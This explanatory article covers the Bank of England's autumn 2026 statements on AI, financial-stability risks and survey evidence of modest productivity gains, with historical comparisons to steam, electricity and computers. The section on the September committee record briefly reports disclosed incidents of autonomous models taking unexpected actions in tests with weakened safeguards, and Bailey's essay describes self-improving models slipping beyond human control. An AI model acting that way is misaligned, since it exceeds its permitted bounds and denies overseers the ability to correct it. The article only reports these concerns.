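# The Bank of England's October 2026 caution about a quick economic payoff from AI

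## What did the Bank of England say about AI's economic payoff?

In early October 2026, press reports said that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, thought artificial intelligence could add a great deal to the British and world economies, but that the gains might be smaller than financial markets expect and take longer to arrive. The reports came at the end of a fortnight in which one of the Bank's committees had reviewed risks to the financial system, Bailey had published an essay on the most advanced AI models, and the BBC had asked him whether an AI bubble could burst. The statements from this period include both a committee's agreed view and Bailey's own views, and the remark that made the headline is the hardest to trace.

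### The Bank and its two policy committees

Most people know the Bank of England for interest rates and banknotes. In *Data governance to set us free*, a speech on the Bank's use of data, Benford said it also regulates banks, building societies, insurers and large investment firms, oversees payment systems, lends to the financial system when it needs support, and steps in when a firm gets into difficulty.

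The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays commercial banks on their deposits, with the aim of keeping inflation at 2%. Bank Rate influences what households and companies pay to borrow. The MPC left it at 3.75% in September 2026, according to the Bank's *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). AI matters to the MPC mainly because it could raise output per hour of work, which can let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices.

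The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), by contrast, must identify, monitor and act against systemic risks, meaning dangers to the financial system as a whole, under the legal objective reprinted in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). For example, it can require banks to build up a countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion against losses, in good times and let them run it down in bad ones.

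The MPC has to judge what will probably happen so that it can set a suitable interest rate. The FPC looks for what could go wrong, including things it thinks unlikely, so an FPC warning about AI is not a forecast that AI will disappoint.

Bailey, governor since 2020, chairs both committees. He also heads the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial markets. He speaks as governor in his essays and interviews, and people in markets listen closely, but the other committee members have not agreed to his wording.

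### Productivity and valuation

The "payoff" here mostly means productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. If a ten-person law office that drafts 50 contracts a week buys an AI system and then drafts 60 with the same staff and hours, its productivity has risen by 20% on either measure. If the staff stayed late to draft the extra ten, output per worker would still be up by 20%, but output per hour would have risen by less or not at all. Building a data centre also adds to national output during construction, but that spending on AI is little guide to whether the businesses that later use the data centre will get more done.

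Valuation is the price investors put on a company, often judged against its earnings. If a company makes £1 billion a year in profit and its shares are worth £20 billion in total, it trades at 20 times earnings. At £50 billion it would trade at 50 times earnings, and anyone buying at that price presumably expects much larger profits later.

A company's value depends on when its profits arrive as well as how large they are. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay about 68p today for a pound of profit due in five years, and about 46p for the same pound due in ten. A delay therefore makes a company worth less now, even if all the hoped-for profit eventually arrives. The remark credited to Bailey covers both possibilities, that profits will be smaller than expected and that they will come later, and either could mean that share prices are too high.

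### The September meeting and its record

The FPC met on 25 September 2026, and the Bank published the minutes on 30 September as the September edition of its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (Bank of England, 2026). AI was one of several worries. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes the committee's main judgement that "the likelihood that interconnected vulnerabilities in the financial system crystallise has risen", meaning that these weaknesses had become more likely to turn into actual losses.

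Much of the reason lay outside technology. The committee pointed to government bond yields, the return on lending to a government, which in several advanced economies had reached levels not seen since 2008, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). It was also concerned about hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to trade British government bonds (gilts), and about private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The war involving Iran had pushed up energy prices and borrowing costs. Lyon's *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (2026) reported that committee members thought this had made credit markets and share prices more likely to fall together. Still, the financial system had coped so far, and the committee described market adjustments as "mostly gradual".

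The fullest account of what the committee said about AI and money comes from the Russian trade press. ServerNews' *Банк Англии призвал не ждать скорой экономической выгоды от ИИ* (2026), roughly "The Bank of England urged people not to expect a quick economic payoff from AI", summarised the record from an article in the British magazine Computer Weekly. According to ServerNews, the committee noted that AI companies were paying for more of their investment with debt, that their finances were hard for outsiders to assess, and that circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, was becoming more common. The committee was concerned that all this makes risk harder to judge and could make losses larger if expectations are not met. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported that the debt had reached about $450 billion worldwide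 by early September.

The committee also observed that forecasts of economic growth and the public finances rest partly on the expectation that AI will raise productivity considerably. If forecasters and investors revised that expectation, both the price of AI-related assets and the market for government debt could move.

Some round numbers, which are not the Bank's, illustrate the reasoning. An economy with output of £3 trillion a year would reach about £3.23 trillion after five years of 1.5% growth, but about £3.15 trillion after five years of 1% growth, a gap of close to £80 billion a year. A government that collects 40p in tax from each pound of output would then have a little over £30 billion less revenue a year, and would have to borrow more, tax more or spend less. Lenders who expect the extra borrowing may ask for a higher yield straight away. If an expected productivity boom didn't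 happen, even people who own no AI shares could therefore be affected through taxes, public services or mortgage costs.

The word "partly" is important in the committee's claim because ServerNews gives no figure for how much of anyone's growth forecast depends on AI. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the missing revenue would be a minor problem or a crisis. The point still carries some weight because the committee made it when government borrowing costs were already unusually high.

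The record also covered incidents that developers had disclosed over the summer, in which increasingly autonomous models took unexpected actions in test environments with weakened safeguards. The committee said these reinforced concerns it had set out in July. It also discussed the narrowing gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. That gap matters for security because criminals can use open-weight models too.

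The committee did not tighten its requirements in response. It kept the countercyclical buffer at 2% and judged that British banks had enough capital and plenty of liquid assets.

### Bailey's essay

On the day the record came out, the Bank also published an essay by Bailey, "Frontier AI and the question of governance", in its Insight series. Lyon describes it as the first of several pieces on the technology. The essay is mainly about control of the most capable models, and the economy is a secondary topic.

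Bailey claimed that the most advanced systems have begun to improve themselves through what he calls recursive learning. Unless people can step in effectively, he wrote, the process "resembles a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". This matters more as systems become more capable, and he thought society should keep the power to set limits on them and to change those limits as the technology develops. He proposed starting with rigorous testing, before and after a model's release, rather than with regulation. Dina reports that he expected regulators could over time turn the results into standards for the financial system.

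Central bankers are interested in AI largely because of cyberattacks. Bailey wrote that frontier AI makes attacks on the financial system larger and more sophisticated, so the Bank can no longer consider the safety of payment networks and banks separately from progress in AI.

On the economy, Ingham quotes him as calling the potential benefits "immense" and saying that AI might "contribute substantially to economic prosperity". The press later attributed this optimism to him along with a caution that markets expected too much too soon, but the caution is not in any passage that Ingham, Lyon or Dina quotes.

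### The BBC interview

The next day, Thursday 1 October, Bailey spoke to Mitchell Labiak and Faisal Islam of the BBC, and this time he discussed share prices. According to Dina, he said the Bank was watching the money going into AI "very carefully". Asked whether an AI bubble could burst, he answered, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." He expected "some shocks" to markets and said the Bank's task was to ensure the financial system could withstand them. He said AI had "great potential to strengthen growth" and carried "substantial risks".

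He said prices are at risk because everybody is "currently priced to be a winner", whereas in the past not everybody has won. As an example, he said, "Google was not the first market leader in internet search. It was Netscape," and added that nobody remembers Netscape today.

The example is slightly off, because Netscape was known for its web browser, and the early leaders in search were companies such as Yahoo and AltaVista. The point still holds, partly because of simple arithmetic. If five rival companies each have a share price that makes sense only if they capture 40% of the same market, investors have paid for 200% of that market. At least some of them will lose money, however well the technology does. The internet did change the economy, but many people who bought shares in its early leading companies still did badly.

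City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that Bailey used almost the same "priced to be a winner" line before a House of Lords committee earlier in the year, and also said that investors "could overvalue the whole thing". An investor can guard against backing a loser like Netscape by buying shares in every contender, but that doesn't help if the whole group is overpriced.

Bailey also said in the interview that AI had become a much more powerful way to find weaknesses in software, which could make it a powerful weapon in the wrong hands. He talked about deepfakes too. In June, fake images of him in a physical fight with the politician Nigel Farage had spread on X. The Bank had struggled to find out where they came from, and he wanted the technology industry to help. He added that AI can speed up the work the Bank's staff do to support the MPC.

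According to Dina, Bailey said that prices might fall but did not say by how much or when. Dina does not report him saying that AI's benefits to the economy would arrive late.

### The remark about smaller and later gains

In a 7 October report that opens with Bailey, ServerNews says that a lot of money is going into AI and that the technology can contribute significantly to the British and world economies, but that the effect may fall short of what financial markets expect and may take longer to arrive than people had assumed. ServerNews credits all of this to a Computer Weekly article about the Bank's warning on AI debt.

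The passage paraphrases Bailey without quoting him directly, and it has been translated from English into Russian. No original statement by him has been found, so the remark is known through press reports and its exact wording is unreliable. The meaning would change considerably depending on whether he said "may" or "will", or "markets" or "some investors".

Computer Weekly may have been summing up several statements at once. The first half of the October remark is close to the essay's line about contributing substantially to prosperity. The second half resembles an earlier FPC statement about "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", which Taaffe-Maguire (2026) quoted in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, an article on the Bank's July stability report. Scale and timing are also the two things at issue in the October remark. It is equally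 possible that Bailey made the remark on another occasion around that time.

Either way, a later lecture gives good reason to think the view is Bailey's own. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reported that he warned at the University of Zurich on 9 November that investors may be pricing in gains that come late or never come. Alencar (2026), in *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*, described the speech in similar terms. Because he gave the lecture in November, it cannot be the source of the October reports.

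The ServerNews headline goes further than the article. In the article, the governor says that gains may be slow, but the headline describes the Bank as an institution urging people not to expect them soon. The FPC, which does speak for the Bank on financial risk, said that these markets could suffer if expectations about AI turn out wrong.

Some of the gloomier material in the ServerNews report does not come from the Bank. ServerNews adds forecasts from the research firm Gartner and the consultancy Bain & Company about how long investors may wait for a return and how much revenue the industry will need. It also suggests that customers may choose cheap open models over those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some AI suppliers may go out of business before the investment pays off, without attributing either idea to Bailey or the committee. Neither Bailey nor the FPC, in any of these accounts,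 estimated how large the productivity gains would be or named a year by which they should arrive.

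## How much has AI raised British productivity so far?

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of 5 November, published about a month after the October reports, included an estimate of the gains so far. British firms thought AI had raised their output per worker by around 0.5% over the past three years. This figure comes from a survey of executives, not official statistics. The Bank concluded that there was evidence of only a modest rise in productivity from AI. Most other evidence also suggests a modest rise, though an effect this small is hard to measure.

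### What half a per cent amounts to

Bank staff estimated from the survey figure that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. Spread evenly over three years, the 0.5% gain comes to about 0.17 points a year (0.5 ÷ 3). If firms made the whole gain in the two and a half years from early 2024 to mid-2026, it comes to 0.2 points a year (0.5 ÷ 2.5). If 0.2% came before 2024, the remaining 0.3% over those two and a half years comes to 0.12 points a year, which would fit the bottom of the range.

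The Bank's preferred measures suggest that output per worker has recently been growing by around 1.5% a year. AI would then account for roughly a tenth of that growth. In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, 0.5% is worth £15 billion a year, a substantial sum but not enough to change the country's prospects.

### How the Bank gets the figure from firms

The estimate is based on the Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of chief financial officers at small, medium and large UK businesses (Bank of England, *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank and several other institutions, gives the fullest account of the panel's AI questions. Recruiters choose firms at random from businesses with at least ten employees, phone a senior executive at each and then move that person to an online panel, so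 the Bank knows a real manager is answering. About 2,000 British firms took part in the round from November 2025 to January 2026.

The researchers asked executives how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" in their business over the past three years. The executives picked from a scale that ran from a large negative effect, through no effect, to a large positive one. The researchers then counted small gains as 2.5% and large gains as 7.5%, with the same values for losses, and averaged the answers, giving more weight to firms with more employees.

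Some made-up shares show how this produces a figure like the Bank's. Suppose firms with 84% of employees report no effect, firms with 14% report a small gain (2.5%) and firms with 2% report a large one (7.5%). The average gain is then 0.14 × 2.5% + 0.02 × 7.5% = 0.5%.

The average depends heavily on the values assigned to the answers. If the typical "small" gain in this example were 1%, the average would drop to about 0.3%. If it were 4%, the average would be about 0.7%. A firm with a 20% gain would still count as 7.5%, so the method could also miss a few very large successes. The 0.5% figure is a reasonable summary of the answers, but it isn't precise to a tenth of a point.

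The sample also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees and, because it covers businesses, offers no direct evidence about state schools, hospitals or government departments. The Bank applies the result to the whole economy when it compares 0.1 to 0.2 points with national productivity growth. This assumes that AI has had a broadly similar effect on organisations outside the sample.

### Why firms may misjudge their own gains

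To measure how much AI has raised productivity, an executive has to compare the business with how it would have performed without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose sales per employee at a parts wholesaler rose by 4% over three years, during which the company also lost a big customer and replaced its warehouse system. The finance chief can calculate the 4% from the accounts, but can only guess how much of it came from AI.

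The guess could easily be too high, because executives who approved the spending on AI have an interest in believing it worked. They may also hear from staff that reports take half the time and assume the company is producing more, when it is producing the same reports with less effort. Even a correct guess can overstate the national gain. If AI helps one travel agency win bookings from another, the first agency's sales per employee go up, but agencies across the country sell about the same number of holidays.

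The Bank's figure could also be too low. Employees often use chatbots without telling their managers, and an executive who has noticed nothing will probably answer "no effect" even if there has been a small gain. Across the four countries in the study, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity. If each of their firms had gained 0.3%, the average would rise by nearly 0.3 points, more than half the Bank's figure.

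Even if executives judged AI's effect perfectly, the survey's three-year total wouldn't show how much AI is adding to productivity now, because it includes a period when fewer firms used AI and the tools were weaker. A total of 0.5% could mean a steady gain of about 0.17 points a year, or 0.05 points in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.3 in the most recent.

Yotzov and colleagues checked the panel against other data and found that the sales and staff numbers firms reported matched their published accounts well. Firms' year-ahead forecasts of their own sales and employment also predicted the outcomes well. This is a reason to trust what these executives say about sales and headcount, but it doesn't show that they can separate the effect of AI from everything else.

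Comparing British firms that use AI with those that don't would avoid relying on anyone's opinion, but it has a worse flaw, because the firms that use AI tend to be larger, more productive and better-paying. Many of them presumably had these advantages before they started using AI, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect.

### Other reasons for the recent pickup

British productivity has recently been growing by about 1.5% a year, faster than the 1% the MPC assumes for the long run. Growth picked up from early 2024 because firms slowed their hiring while output kept growing. AI could cause this, but the Bank gives more weight to other explanations.

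The Bank thinks much of the pickup comes from the end of labour hoarding. Workers were hard to find in 2022 and 2023, so many firms kept more of them than they needed. If a hotel group employs 110 people for work that 100 could do, the same staff can handle a 10% rise in bookings, and output per worker rises by 10% without anyone getting better at their job. This gain can happen only once, and the Bank's Agents, its staff who gather reports from businesses around the country, say that some firms have now cut their headcount as far as they can.

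Higher labour costs may also have raised productivity. The government has increased the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for most adult workers, and employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls. Both make low-paid workers more expensive to employ, and losing low-paid jobs raises average productivity even if no remaining worker produces more. For example, if 90 workers each produce £60,000 a year and ten each produce £25,000, the average is £56,500. Losing two of the lower-paid jobs raises the average by 1.1% but reduces total output by 0.9%. The Bank is unsure how large this effect has been. It doesn't expect either the labour-cost effect or the end of hoarding to keep lifting productivity growth for long, whereas gains from AI would probably last.

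To judge between these explanations, the Bank compared industries. If AI were behind most of the pickup, output per job should have accelerated mainly where AI is most useful. It did accelerate in information and communication, which is heavily exposed to AI, but only to a rate no higher than its pre-pandemic average. It also accelerated in shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants, where AI is less useful. Productivity growth varies no more between industries than it did before the pandemic, and employment growth has weakened in many of them at once. This pattern looks more like a business cycle than a new technology spreading from one industry to the next.

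This is decent evidence that AI is not the main cause, but much weaker evidence on whether AI contributed 0.1 points or 0.4, because normal fluctuations in industry data would obscure such a small difference. Growth in information and communication might also have been slower without AI, in which case AI produced a real gain even if the sector only returned to its old growth rate.

On 17 November, after the Bank's report, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its first estimates for July to September 2026. Output per worker was 2.0% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since early 2018, excluding the pandemic. Output per hour rose 2.5%, because output rose 2.0% while hours worked fell 0.5%.

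AI may have contributed to these numbers, but output per hour also rises when firms stop hoarding labour or when the economy loses some of its least productive jobs. The total can't be used to tell these causes apart. More than half of the year's growth in output per hour also came in a single quarter, and the ONS advises people to look at longer trends.

The Bank estimates that new AI-related activity has accounted for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026, but it attributes this to companies that develop and install AI, not to productivity gains among their customers.

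### Jobs and hiring

On average, firms in the Decision Maker Panel reported that AI had made almost no difference to how many people they employ. The Bank also cites several studies that found no clear evidence of AI reducing total employment. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey, 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI had seen no effect on the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles had not changed, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported an ONS finding that only 4% of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount.

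The Agents have noticed that firms that adopt AI have become less likely to hire people or replace those who leave, though not much more likely to dismiss anyone. These surveys could miss that change. Suppose a company of 1,000 people loses 100 a year and normally replaces them all. If AI lets it replace only 97, its headcount falls by 0.3%, which an executive might fairly call no effect, but it has 3% fewer vacancies. Employment figures can therefore change little while young people and others find it harder to get a first job.

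Firms expect a bigger effect on jobs in the next few years. Those in the panel think AI will add about 0.9 percentage points a year to their productivity growth over the next three years, roughly half from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. After three years, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 1.35% more output and 13 or 14 fewer employees than it otherwise would have. If it was going to expand anyway, it could do this by hiring fewer people, without cutting existing jobs.

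### What executives in other countries report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries the same questions, so their survey is one of the best comparisons available. The sample sizes below are approximate.

| Country | Who ran the survey | Firms | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 1,100 | November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Bank of England | 2,000 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
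| Germany | Bundesbank | 2,700 | January 2026 |
| Australia | Macquarie University | 600 | December 2025 |

Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using AI, most often to generate text, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity and more than nine in ten reported none on employment. The Bank says the British productivity gain of around 0.5% is in line with what firms in other countries report.

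That agreement suggests that British firms are not unusually bad at using AI. It is weaker evidence that the survey method is accurate, because all four teams used the same questions. If executives tend to overlook small gains, the same error will appear in every country. The four-country average also weights each country by how many firms replied, so Germany counts for much more than the United States, even though the US economy is far larger.

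Executives in the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the following three years, increasing output by 0.8% and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, at 2.25%. The researchers also surveyed workers in the United States, however, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These forecasts also suggest that British firms have become more hopeful since the winter. If the Americans were the most optimistic at 2.25%, British executives must have expected less. By November 2026 the Bank was reporting British expectations of 0.9 points a year, or about 2.7% over three years. The higher figure may well come from another round of the survey, which the researchers had planned for May to July 2026. It is still a forecast, and for it to come true, gains would have to arrive about five times as fast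 as they have so far.

Surveys differ much more on how many firms use AI than on how it has affected them. The British Chambers of Commerce found that 54% of UK firms were using it in 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Among businesses with at least ten employees, the ONS found that the share using some form of AI almost tripled between autumn 2023 and June 2026. Yotzov and colleagues note that published estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold, partly because researchers ask different questions of different people. A firm can count as an AI user whether one person uses a chatbot to tidy up emails or the firm has rebuilt its whole claims department around AI, so a high adoption rate doesn't imply a large gain in output.

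### Why large savings on tasks become small national gains

Controlled studies of single tasks, such as writing a report or a piece of code, often find that people finish in 20 to 50% less time with AI. The figure of 0.5% for national productivity can also be right, because it covers all the work people do, while the task studies cover only work that AI helps with.

A lot of work involves lifting patients, driving vans, cooking meals or talking to people in person, and chatbots offer little help with most of it. Even where AI could help, people use it for only some of the work. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours, or 4% of a 37.5-hour week.

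Somebody has to check what AI produces. A lawyer who gets a draft contract in two minutes still has to read it, and finding and correcting one invented clause can take more time than the draft saved. Any time left over doesn't necessarily increase output. The lawyer might take on another client, but she might also go home earlier, answer more emails or spend longer polishing the contract. If she is paid for the same hours and completes the same number of contracts, the statistics will show no productivity gain.

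The savings shrink quickly. For example, suppose an office has 100 people who each work 37.5 hours a week, and AI cuts the time for suitable tasks by 30%.

| Step | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All working time | 100 people × 37.5 hours | 3,750 |
| Work that AI could speed up | 20% of all hours | 750 |
| Work where people actually use it | A quarter of that work | 187.5 |
| Time saved at first | 30% of those hours | 56 |
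| Time saved after checking | Two-thirds of the saving | 37.5 |
| Time that goes into extra output | Half of what remains | 19 |

Nineteen hours out of 3,750 is 0.5%, the same as the Bank's figure. People in this office spend an average of 1.5 hours a week on AI-assisted work, including time spent checking it, which also matches what the executives reported about themselves.

The assumptions are invented, and other combinations would give the same answer, so this calculation is not an estimate of where the time really goes. It does show that a 30% saving on tasks and a 0.5% gain overall can both be correct. Raising the saving on each task from 30% to 50% would lift the overall gain only to about 0.8%. If people instead used AI for half of the suitable work and put all the time they saved into extra output, the gain would reach 2%, even with no improvement in the technology. Much of the case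 for a slow payoff depends on how quickly firms can make those changes.

### What the official figures can miss

An effect of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year is smaller than many of the errors in Britain's productivity statistics. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and Britain has not had a good count of the hours. For years the ONS relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of people how long they worked. People on holiday are less likely to reply, so when statisticians filled the gaps with earlier answers, they sometimes counted hours that nobody had worked. This overcount probably grew as fewer people answered the survey.

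In September 2026 the ONS introduced a method of measuring productivity that combines several sources and makes a separate allowance for leave. Taylor's *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (2026) reports that output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, not 0.7% as previously estimated. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) likewise found that growth from 2007 to 2019 was twice as fast as people had thought. The ONS revision of 0.6 percentage points a year is at least three times the contribution that the Bank attributes to AI. Economists had spent a decade debating the causes of a slowdown whose size they had badly misjudged, and the error had nothing to do with AI. Estimates of output per worker changed much less, because most of the error was in the measurement of hours worked.

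Estimates of AI's share of productivity growth also depend on how workers are counted. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) compares output per worker using the Labour Force Survey and using the tax authority's payroll records. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 0.3% on the survey data and by 2.8% on the payroll data. The Bank's estimate for AI would add up to between 0.2% and 0.35% over those seven quarters. AI could therefore account for practically all of the growth on the survey data, but only about a tenth on the payroll data. A tenth is the better estimate, because the payroll figures are more reliable and the new ONS method gives similar results. A year earlier, however, someone using official data correctly could have concluded that AI accounted for practically all of the growth.

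The most recent figures are still uncertain. According to The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*, a problem collecting survey answers in May and June 2026 moved the estimate of annual growth in output per hour from 0.6% to 0.7%, a change as large as the lower end of the Bank's range for AI. The ONS has since put growth for the same year at 1.7%, using the new method and revised output figures. Payroll records won't resolve this uncertainty, because the tax authority has dropped its plan to make employers report detailed working hours. The ONS still labels its productivity estimates "official statistics in development" and plans to publish figures for individual industries on the new basis in March 2027.

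Because of these revisions, nobody can yet check the 0.5% against the national totals. The revisions do not change the figure, which comes from firms' own answers.

Output is hard to measure too, especially when its quality changes. If an accountant uses AI to catch more mistakes in a client's tax return but charges the same fee, the client is better off, but recorded output may not change. If a small business gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a consultant, measured output could even fall, because the consultant's fee disappears from the figures and the free advice never enters them. And if AI halves the cost of translation and translators halve their prices, they could do twice the work for the same revenue, but statisticians will record the extra output only if their price index picks up the fall in prices.

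Unrecorded improvements in quality would have to be very large to overturn the Bank's conclusion. To raise AI's contribution from 0.2 to 1 percentage point a year, these benefits would have to grow by 0.8% of output every year. In a £3 trillion economy, that means £24 billion in the first year and about £48 billion in the second. Some of what AI produces is also worse than what it replaces, such as a customer helpline that no longer solves customers' problems, and the statistics can miss that decline just as easily.

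## Why might large gains take years to arrive?

A small gain so far does not rule out a large one later. Bailey had argued this from economic history in speeches well before October 2026. Steam, electricity and computers all changed how people worked, but each took decades to have its full effect on productivity.

### Bailey's account of Britain's slowdown

In *Growth*, a March 2025 lecture at the University of Leicester, Bailey asked what could raise Britain's growth rate and keep it up. He returned to the question in *Can AI make cutlery?*, a May 2026 speech at the annual feast of Sheffield's cutlery makers.

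He starts from potential growth, the rate at which the economy can expand without pushing up inflation. In Sheffield he said it had averaged about 2.8% a year from 1990 to 2006, with productivity (output per unit of labour) contributing 2.4 percentage points and a growing labour supply 0.4. In the fifteen years or so since the financial crisis, it has averaged 1.3%, with 0.4 points from productivity and 0.8 from labour supply (the parts presumably don't add up because of rounding). An economy growing at 2.8% a year expands by about 51% in fifteen years, compared with about 21% at 1.3%. The Leicester figures cover slightly different years but show a similar slowdown, from 2.6% in 1990 to 2008 to 1.3% in 2009 to 2019.

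Both speeches came before the ONS revised its figures for hours worked in September 2026, so some of the growth that Bailey credited to labour supply probably came from productivity. The slowdown remains, though, because growth in national income per head, which is calculated without data on hours, fell from 2.0% a year before the crisis to 0.6% after it.

Bailey describes two main ways economies grow. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist, emphasised trade, because a bigger market lets people specialise and so produce more. Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century, emphasised technology, as new inventions replace old ones. Bailey thinks each depends on the other. Without inventions, extra trade would add less and less, and a country closed to trade would gain less from its inventions.

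The inventions that matter most in this account are general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use and which keep improving and lead to further inventions. Bailey includes the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and computing together with the internet. He leaves out the cheap steel that Henry Bessemer brought to Sheffield in the 1850s, because steel is a product, however widely used.

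Once nearly everyone has a technology, it adds little more to growth, and the next one may not be ready. Bailey thinks Britain has been in such a gap for about fifteen years, and that AI, perhaps combined with robotics, is the technology most likely to end it. He accepts that the financial crisis, Covid, wars and slower population growth may also have slowed growth. In Leicester he said the evidence pointed more to fading technology than to the financial crisis, because productivity growth in the major economies seems to have slowed before the crisis began. He also expects an ageing population to limit the supply of workers, so growth would depend more on productivity.

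### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Bailey cites, estimated how much steam then added to growth in British output per worker. His 2003 paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which calculates a technology's contribution from how much of it the economy installed and how much cheaper it became.

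One horsepower of steam cost about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, after adjusting for inflation. Crafts multiplied the saving of £3.90 by the roughly 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, which gives almost £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He then added the contributions of the extra engines and of the railways.

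In his totals, steam contributed only 0.01 points a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, a period that began about 80 years after Watt's patent. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt.

The wait was mainly due to the early steam engines, which worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that a water wheel remained cheaper for many users. Steam did not provide as much power as water in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but they needed strong, reliable boilers, which textile mills could not get at a reasonable price until the 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Even then,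 mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used almost none.

Railways were much quicker. The first major line opened in 1830, Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, and railways account for 0.26 of the 0.38 points that steam contributed at its peak. Once engineers had a workable engine and investors were willing to pay for track, a new use of steam could affect the whole economy within about twenty years.

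Crafts's estimates also weaken part of Bailey's account, which treats late Victorian Britain as an earlier example of a gap between technologies. Crafts found that steam's fading after 1870 could have lowered growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, which he considered too little to explain a national slowdown. This objection doesn't automatically apply to the slowdown after 2008, because computers had contributed much more than steam ever did, but it is a reason not to treat the gap theory as settled.

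### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for the next few decades. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

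Paul David and Gavin Wright explain the delay largely by the way factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shafts, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts. Many owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, which drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but changed little about how the work was done.

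The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in a lighter, single-storey building, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. Materials moved through the factory faster, and workers spent less time carrying them.

Owners had good reason to wait because their old factories still worked. Suppose a new electric factory cost $100,000 and saved $6,000 a year, and the loan to build it cost 7% a year. An owner who scrapped a sound steam-powered factory would lose $1,000 a year. The owner would probably choose electricity when the old building wore out. Electricity also became cheaper from about 1914 to 1917, as large power stations replaced small generators at individual plants. According to Devine (1983), steam supplied around 80% of the power to drive factory machines at the turn of the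 century, and electric motors supplied about 78% by 1929.

Electricity was only part of the reason productivity rose in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to keep experienced workers and organise their work well. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other.

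*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), an earlier comparison of the three technologies, estimated that electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to US growth from 1919 to 1929. About 0.7 points of this came from the wider benefits of redesigning factories, and only about 0.3 points came from the equipment alone.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, while companies were buying computers.

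David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, compared three explanations for the apparent lack of productivity gains from computers. Statisticians might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive. David favoured the last. A new general-purpose technology needs new skills, kinds of organisation, laws and habits, which he thought usually take decades to put in place. Along the way, companies spend money on ideas that fail. He called himself a cautious optimist and warned that nothing guarantees the gains will come.

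Crafts doubted that there was much of a paradox, and thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. He estimated that computers, software and communications equipment were already adding 0.69 percentage points a year to US growth between 1974 and 1990. That was more than steam had ever contributed in Britain and about twice what electricity had contributed before 1919. The total effect was modest because computers were still a small part of the economy. Computers made up only about 5% of American business equipment by the late 1980s, and half that a decade earlier, according to Syverson's lecture slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022).

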